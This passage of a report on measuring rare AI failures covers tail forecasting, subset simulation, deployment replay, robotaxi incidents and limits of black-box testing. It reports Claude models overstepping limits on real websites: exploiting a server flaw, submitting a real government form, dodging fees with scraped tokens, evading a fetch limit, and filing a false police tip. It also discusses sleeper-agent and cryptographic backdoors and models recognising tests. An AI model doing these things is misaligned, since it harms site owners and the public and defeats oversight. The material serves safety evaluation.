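For example, suppose that the highest probability is typically 0.1% in 100 requests and 1% in 1,000. The values of −log p are 6.91 and 4.61, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by two-thirds. For 10,000 requests, −log p should be 3.07, a probability of about 4.6%. For 100,000, it should be 2.05, or about 13%. Multiplying the probability by ten each time would instead give 10% and 100%.

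The forecast is sensitive to errors in the starting figures. If the first probability were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 8%, and if it were 0.05%, the forecast would be 18%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores, which reduces the effect of any single score, but they acknowledge that the results still depend on which requests happen to be in the test.

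### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiment covered 19 subjects on which a model should refuse to give instructions. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results for larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the test requests instead of only the riskiest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

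| What they forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The share of requests above a chosen probability, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| The chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, so most forecasts were useful but some were far off. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because underestimating is the worse error when the forecast informs a decision to release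 a model.

The last row of the table matters because small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous.

Most of these experiments required more than black-box access, because Jones and colleagues read the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the model. This takes much less computation than sampling, but many commercial services don't allow it. They also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku using only its outputs, sampling at least 100 for each of 10,000 requests. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

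An outside tester could repeat that experiment, but the number of outputs sampled limits how small a probability the tester can detect. A request with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually produce no failures in 100 outputs, and an observed rate of zero gives no usable score. When fewer than ten requests showed any failure, Jones and colleagues raised the number of outputs to 500 per request.

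They also ran a test closer to an agent's work, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts for jobs in areas such as sales and medicine and measuring how often it chose, for instance, the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. Their estimates were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. They note that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

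The biggest assumption is that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. If a shop sampled its test requests from last month's conversations, the forecast would hold for next month's as long as customers kept asking the same kinds of thing, but not for a fraudster who changes tactics after each refusal. The experiments also covered sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test, so going from 1,000 requests to a billion would mean extrapolating a thousand times further than anyone has checked.

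### Subset simulation

Another approach is to reach a rare failure through several steps, each fairly common. If one response in ten is longer than 500 tokens, and one in ten of those is longer than 1,000, then one response in 100 is longer than 1,000. Engineers use this method, called subset simulation, to estimate small failure probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models with a program called RareTrap, which needs only prompts and responses.

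RareTrap first needs a precise distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The prompts need not make sense. It then works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random prompts and score each response for severity, for example by its length.
2. Find the score that the top 100 responses reach, and make it the first threshold.
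3. Make small random changes to the prompts behind those 100 responses. Keep a changed prompt only if its response still reaches the threshold. The acceptance rule also takes account of how likely the new prompt was in the original distribution.
4. After 900 new runs there are again 1,000 prompts, all above the threshold. Set a higher threshold at their top tenth, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the current prompts reach the target, and record the exact share.

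The estimate is the final share multiplied by 0.1 for each completed step. With three completed steps and a final share of 0.2, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. This takes 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary random runs would have a 48% chance of containing no failures.

A very similar test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort. The thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about 23% of the last set reached the target of 6,000, so the estimate was 2.3 in 10,000.

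### What RareTrap found

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for over-long output (at least 20,000 tokens) and extreme repetition. Both can waste a lot of money without showing up in average scores. The repetition score is close to 1 when nearly every short sequence of tokens has already appeared in the response, and the target was 0.99. The table shows four of the models, each with two sets of prompts, one built from the model's own vocabulary and the other from the vocabulary of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

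| Model | Over-long, own vocabulary | Over-long, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetitive, own vocabulary | Repetitive, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% | 57.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.04% | 0.61% |

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. Nemotron looks far worse than Mistral on one set of prompts and better on the other. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that the figures are controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often a model fails in deployment, where few customers type 40 random tokens.

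In a test of two frontier models for over-long output, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort did so on 0.03%. In nearly every such case, GPT-5.4 used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts to Claude, which must have lowered its rate. But even if all of Claude's long responses came from the other 27%, the rate among those prompts would be only about 0.12%.

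In four configurations where failures were common enough to estimate by ordinary sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with the direct estimate. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those checks.

For a refund agent, the main difficulty would be finding a suitable severity score. Length has many intermediate values, so RareTrap can use it to measure progress toward a failure. But a payment to the wrong customer either happens or doesn't, and Yang and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no outcome gives a search no guidance until the first failure appears. The shop could use the size of the refund error or the number of steps the agent took, but either measure would guide the search to the right failures only if it rises as a serious mistake gets closer.

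### Importance sampling

A tester who can alter the model can use a more direct method, importance sampling, which makes the failure common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain request once in 10,000 times, and an altered copy gives the same harmful responses half the time. Each one is then 5,000 times more likely from the copy, so the tester counts it as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful. They count as 250/5,000, or 0.05 failures, and 0.05/500 is one in 10,000, the original rate.

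In practice, the correction differs for each response x:

weight = (probability of x from the original model) / (probability of x from the altered model).

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. As they acknowledge, the method requires the model's weights, so a black-box tester cannot use it, but a developer could and then publish the results.

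Yang and colleagues extended the method to much rarer events by retraining the weights of the altered copy. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish in other ways. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, their version was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. But the models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and the events were chosen to be easy to verify.

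The altered copy has to produce every important kind of failure. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the copy produces only the first. The estimate will probably be one in 20,000, half the true rate, and you won't be able to tell from the samples that the second kind of failure is missing.

Importance sampling in these studies estimates only how often one fixed request goes wrong, whereas RareTrap estimates how often a failure occurs across a distribution of prompts. A shop needs to know both the failure rate for each request and the mix of requests that customers send.

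### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic way to get the right mix of test conversations is to sample them from records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

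OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

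The simulation did less well against the simplest alternative, which is to assume that rates won't change. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. Many rates had barely moved since the previous model, which favours that assumption. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they used GPT-5.4 to replay its own earlier conversations, so that any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users ask. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect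 simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because their replies depend on live systems that a replayed agent must not change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool replies for coding agents, and gave it the original conversation, the code files, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, that fell to 11.6%.

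An outsider can't see private conversations but can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A shop could do better with its own records if they cover the kinds of request the new agent will receive.

The rule of three still applies when conversations are replayed. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Replaying the same records more times won't reveal a failure that depends on a hidden trigger no recorded user has typed.

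Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does with outputs. For the refund agent, suppose 1% of conversations involve a disputed payment and nearly all serious mistakes happen there. A tester who replays only those conversations needs about 30,000 runs without a serious mistake, instead of three million, to bound the overall rate of such mistakes at one in a million. The tester has to know in advance where the mistakes happen, because the bound leaves out any failures in the other 99% of conversations.

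## Evidence from systems in use

In real use, stresses combine in ways nobody planned, such as a power cut, a traffic jam and a queue for remote help on the same afternoon. Replayed conversations and simulators may not include such combinations, because they are limited to conditions that have already occurred or that somebody thought to build. Mistakes in real use also have consequences, so customers, police and passers-by notice some that no automatic check was designed to catch. A large service also handles enough cases to reveal failures that a test would need millions of trials to find.

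Records from real use are harder to interpret than experiments. After a power cut, for example, nobody can repeat the same afternoon with the power on to see what the cut changed. Companies also choose much of what they publish. And they keep updating their software, so several years of records cover several different systems.

Driverless cars have an unusually full public record. US regulators have required operators to report crashes since 2021, and bystanders can film cars that get stuck.

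### The minimal risk condition

A refund agent that can't go on can end the conversation, but a moving car has to reach a safe state first. The engineering society SAE International calls this state the minimal risk condition in J3016, its standard vocabulary for driving automation. The car is stable and stopped, which reduces the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A car with no driver has to reach this state by itself, and might do so by stopping in the lane, pulling out of traffic or returning to a depot, depending on what has gone wrong.

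The risk that remains after the stop depends on the surroundings. A car that stops on a quiet street is hardly a problem, but one that stops in a busy intersection can hold up an ambulance.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which Waymo's driverless taxis switched on their hazard lights and stopped without crossing. Others stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reports cars stopping mid-ride across the city.

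The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where vehicles stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request a confirmation check before it crosses. With so many lights out at once, these requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

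Waymo reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It doesn't report how many cars got stuck, how many requests they made or how long they waited, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. Even a low failure rate could have meant a lot of harm. If 70 cars had stalled, the success rate would have been about 99%, but up to 70 intersections would have been blocked.

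The videos also can't show whether a stationary car had abandoned its trip or was waiting for an answer, and an engineer would fix these two problems differently.

### One car and a whole fleet

In an invented example, ten people answer the cars' requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive each minute and few cars have to wait. During a power cut, 40 arrive each minute and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes.

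A tester who drove one car up to a dark traffic light would record a half-minute delay, and repeating the test a thousand times, one car at a time, would give the same result. Ten people are enough to help the cars when they need it for unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once. Amazon's web servers similarly overwhelmed their database when all the caches failed together.

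Stuck cars can also make the queue worse. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That may be difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the invented example, an update that cut requests from 40 a minute to 16 would prevent the queue from forming until the fleet had grown by more than a quarter. Growth can therefore shrink a fleet's margin even if no car drives any differently. Waymo acknowledges that it designed the confirmation checks during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it now has to match them to its current scale.

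One drawback of the update is that a car that asks less often makes more crossings without a second opinion. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency plans with the city and to keep updating its training for first responders. In its account, Waymo doesn't mention adding staff to answer requests.

### 271 million miles

Waymo calculates that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, driven in five metropolitan areas from 2019 to June 2026. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the cars had 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with 2.34 for human drivers. That comes to about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 at the human rate. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 95%, which implies about three crashes instead of 58.

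A gap this large can't be luck, but the human rate is an estimate. Waymo starts from police reports in the areas where it operates and adjusts for where its cars drive. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo then applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 75%. The comparison can't account for some differences, such as the time of day, and these areas get almost no snow. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions the objection that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from automatic emergency braking rather than the driving software.

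An independent study of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic.

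### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its software failed several times to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July.

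On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

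The department pointed out that these incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective actions for similar ones in May. The fix didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. To find out, a regulator would need to know how many work zones the cars passed correctly before and after the fix.

During the power cut, some cars stopped when they could safely have continued, but at freeway work zones they kept driving when they should have stopped or turned off. Making the cars more cautious in general might therefore help at work zones but cause more unnecessary stops in the next power cut.

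### Why the average looks good

According to Auto.cz, Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is no evidence of how the cars drive on them and doesn't contradict the freeway ban.

It also counts only crashes with injuries. Even the broader federal definition of a crash requires contact with a vehicle, a person or property, so neither count includes a car that blocks an intersection for twenty minutes or drives through a work zone without touching anything. Federal data showed no incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, although the May pause covered that city too. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues in Infobae that overall safety figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents.

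An average can hide a weakness even when it covers the right roads and the right kind of harm. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in all conditions. A driverless car has 0.7 in ordinary conditions but 20 in unusual ones, which make up 0.1% of its miles. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.72 per million miles,

which is 82% below the human rate, although the car is five times as dangerous as a person in unusual conditions. Over 271 million miles, it would have about 195 injury crashes, of which only five or six would happen in those conditions. To see the problem, an analyst would have to count the miles driven in unusual conditions separately.

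The lack of collisions in work zones is only mildly reassuring. If cars had entered closed work zones 15 times without a crash, the risk of a crash per entry could still be as high as 18%, by the same reasoning as for failure-free tests.

It is unclear whether the ban makes Californians safer, because some passengers will now take a human-driven car on the freeway instead, and human drivers crash too. Finding out would require comparing the crash rates of driverless and human-driven cars on freeways, including in work zones.

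### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites while being evaluated or used internally. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that in most cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

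| Model | What stood in the way | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A university's public analysis tool returned an error | Found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run the calculations there |
| An unreleased research model | Its practice copy of a government form failed to load, or it closed the copy by accident | Submitted the real form |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A government body charged a fee for access to public data | Used access tokens from public web pages to query the data without paying |
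| Several models, including Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's web-fetching tool had a length limit | Used link-shortening services to get around it |

The first case could easily pass a fault-injection test, because the agent found a workaround when its tool failed. On the open web, where no researcher has limited the available workarounds, a recovery test also has to check whether the agent was allowed to use the one it found.

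The best-known case came from a gap in the model's instructions rather than a blocked task. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Even without such a rule, a sensible person would not have filled in this one.

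The police couldn't have identified the problem from what they received. The name and contact fields were blank, and the tip went to spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic found these cases by reading transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and which tools they called. The review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations and later expanded to tests on live websites, training and internal use, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). Its early searches missed a more serious case, a break-in to a real system from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three other break-ins. Staff found the fourth only after they gathered transcripts to share with the outside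 evaluator METR and noticed a set that the scan had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

The October report shows that these behaviours happen, but not how often. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so even very rare behaviour will turn up. Many of the cases also began with unclear or impossible tasks, which may be more common in evaluations than in ordinary work.

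Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. The new safeguards blocked every reported case when the company tested them, according to Search Engine Journal. That test is necessary, but it doesn't show how the safeguards would handle a workaround nobody has seen yet. Waymo's experience with work zones is a reason to test them on unfamiliar workarounds too.

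### Three faults that lowered answer quality

A service can also get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the systems that run Claude.

| Fault | When it began | When Anthropic began to fix it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | 4 September | Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens |
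| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Servers sometimes favoured tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback until the end of the month. Its own evaluations did not detect the drop in quality that users described. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a garbled word in the middle of a task may not change the final score.

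The evaluations were also too noisy. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had failed, the average score would have fallen by less than a point, while the sampling error alone is about ±1.9 points on a 1,000-question test with a score of 90%.

Some users were much worse off than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation would probably go there too. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Other users saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints look contradictory.

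The token-selection fault had been there longer. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround because the system occasionally dropped the most probable token. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Because batch size depends on traffic, a test on a quiet server could easily have missed it.

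Privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day, but an outside tester could not have checked this claim from the answers alone.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software and plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It has also added a check for unexpected characters. It still asks users to report problems because their reports helped isolate the faults.

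### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. Technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, is one way to achieve robustness but is not required for every system.

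Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. Providers have to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires them to list any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Neither article requires a margin or a degradation curve, though a provider could use one to support its claims.

Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers can check the current text of the Act for any later changes.

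A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Driverless cars come under the EU's vehicle-approval laws instead, but the Commission must take the Act's robustness requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

For a service like Waymo's, the most useful part of Article 15 may be its requirement for "technical and organisational measures", which could include having enough staff to answer the cars' requests.

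## What input-output tests cannot establish

Suppose two refund agents give identical answers to all 10,000 requests in a test. One handles every request properly. The other does too, unless a message contains the word "heliotrope", in which case it refunds whatever sum the customer names. None of the test requests contains that word, so every score, margin and failure rate that a tester can calculate is the same for both agents, and no better analysis of the records could tell them apart.

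Nobody can test every possible message. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 sequences of 20 words, so a tester has to infer from a few requests how the agent will treat the rest. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that the same test results can fit several policies that behave very differently outside the test. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained "sleeper agents" that behaved normally until a particular cue appeared, and common safety training did not remove their response to the cue.

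If the cue is as common in the test as in later use, the tester has some protection. By the rule of three, 10,000 requests without a failure put the failure rate in use at no more than about 0.03%. The rate could be higher if customers produce the cue more often than testers do.

### A trigger that is rare in tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how wrong a tester can be in that case. The calculation uses four quantities:

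- ε is the probability that a test request sets off the trigger.
- δ is the probability that a real request does.
- L is the difference in average harm between requests that set it off and requests that don't, with harm measured from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of test requests, which the tester draws at random.

The tester wants to estimate the system's average harm in use, but doesn't know whether the system is safe or has the trigger. A trigger adds at least δL to that average. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error on at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

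(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof has three steps:

1. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test request sets off the trigger, and both systems produce the same record.
2. The same record leads to the same estimate, but the true values are δL apart. An estimate closer to one of them is wrong by at least δL/2 about the other.
3. The record gives no hint about which system produced it, so the tester favours the wrong one half the time. This makes the expected error at least δL/4 whenever the records match.

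A slightly more careful argument doubles the bound, because the errors on the two systems always add up to at least δL.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test request in 100,000 but in one real request in ten, and always causes the worst outcome. Then ε is 0.00001, δ is 0.1 and L is 1. After 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. The tester will probably see no failures, even though the system fails on 10% of real requests.

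| Tests | Chance of never meeting the trigger | Expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.009 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.001 |

### Where the bound stops applying

Srivastava's worst-case result shows how a trigger would affect a test. Srivastava acknowledges that the result doesn't imply that typical trained models have such a trigger.

The bound also assumes that the tester only draws requests at random from the test mix. One of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car that is rarely tested in snow and then goes to an owner who drives in snow every day. A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in it, and a hundred snowy trips would reveal a fault that affects most of them. Testers can address conditions they can name in advance by choosing better tests.

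The proof also assumes that the two systems behave identically whenever the trigger is off. A weakness that grows gradually breaks this assumption because it affects behavior at stress levels a tester can reach. If an agent's score falls from 97% to 95% and then to 92% as more database calls time out, the tester can see the decline long before the agent becomes unusable. The proof therefore doesn't undermine degradation curves, though a smooth curve can't rule out a separate trigger unrelated to timeouts.

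Finally, the tester in the proof never sees real requests. If 10% of real requests set off the trigger, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one that does. A shop that starts the agent with a few real customers and has staff check every refund would probably discover such a trigger on the first day. This trial would not help against a trigger that waits for a certain date or an unusually large payment.

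### Triggers that a clever tester can't find

Srivastava also considered an adaptive tester, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The construction uses a hash function, which scrambles every input into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The system misbehaves if the number is below ε. However cleverly the tester chooses, each new input has the same chance of setting off the trigger, and the expected error is at least

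(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this is about 0.000002, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. It is so small because the hash function also scrambles customers' requests, so on average the trigger is as rare in use as in the test. The adaptive bound alone therefore doesn't show that a trigger can be common in use and still be missed by a determined search.

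Srivastava needs cryptography for that. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose each input consists of a message x and a code π, and the system misbehaves when f(π) = x, where f is such a function. Whoever holds the key can work out the right code for any message and attach it to every real request, so δ is 1. A tester without the key has to guess, and if the codes are 128 bits long, each guess has about a 3 in 10^39 chance of being right. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved.

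The construction also works only if the tester can neither calculate f nor obtain a real request with its code intact. A tester who could calculate f could choose any code, compute the matching message and send the pair. Every real request carries a valid code, so replaying recorded conversations, as OpenAI does, would set off the trigger unless the removal of identifying details had also removed the code.

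The cryptographic result describes a deliberate backdoor whose builder also controls the requests the system receives in use. This makes the result relevant to sabotage and fraud, but a poor model of a defect that arises by accident in training.

### Does internal access escape the limit?

Srivastava's last theorem appears to favour testers who can look inside. It assumes a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and flags when the trigger is on. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it catches, plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. According to the theorem, a tester can estimate the average harm to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, from

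18 ln(12/η) / (γ² ε_R²)

real requests and as many test requests. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both directions, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 62,000 of each.

The theorem does not hold as printed because its proof contains an algebra error. The error is in the correction meant to recover the average harm on triggered requests from the probe's imperfect labels. If a trigger is on for 10% of requests and always causes harm, and the system is otherwise harmless, the true average harm across all requests is 10%. With that 90% probe and unlimited data, the printed formulas give about 1.2%.

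Even if the algebra were fixed, the comparison would be unfair, because this tester's advantage comes from real requests, which the black-box tester did not get. Anyone who has a random sample of real requests and can score the results can run the system on them and average the harm, without a probe. By the statistical inequality Srivastava uses, about 740 requests are enough for the precision in the example.

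Measuring how many triggers the probe catches is also difficult. A tester would need examples in which the trigger is known to be on, and anyone who had those examples would already have found the trigger.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A model can behave differently in tests without a secret code if the tests look different from real use. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean either the ability to recognise a test or the tendency to mention it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the ability to recognise tests in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including public chats and coding sessions. After reading each transcript, a model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated it did.

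The main result is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

The wording of the question can change the answer. On one set of coding tasks and one set of office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never pointed to a test when asked about the requester's motive, but nearly always did when asked where the same transcripts came from. No single question worked best for every model, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each.

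These scores don't show that a model would recognise a realistic test. Many of the test transcripts were short exam-style questions, while the real ones included long coding sessions, so a model could do well by noticing the type of task. Writing style also mattered. All the models in one comparison rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than real conversations with other models. Having a different model rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove such differences. This complicates tests that replay old conversations with a new model.

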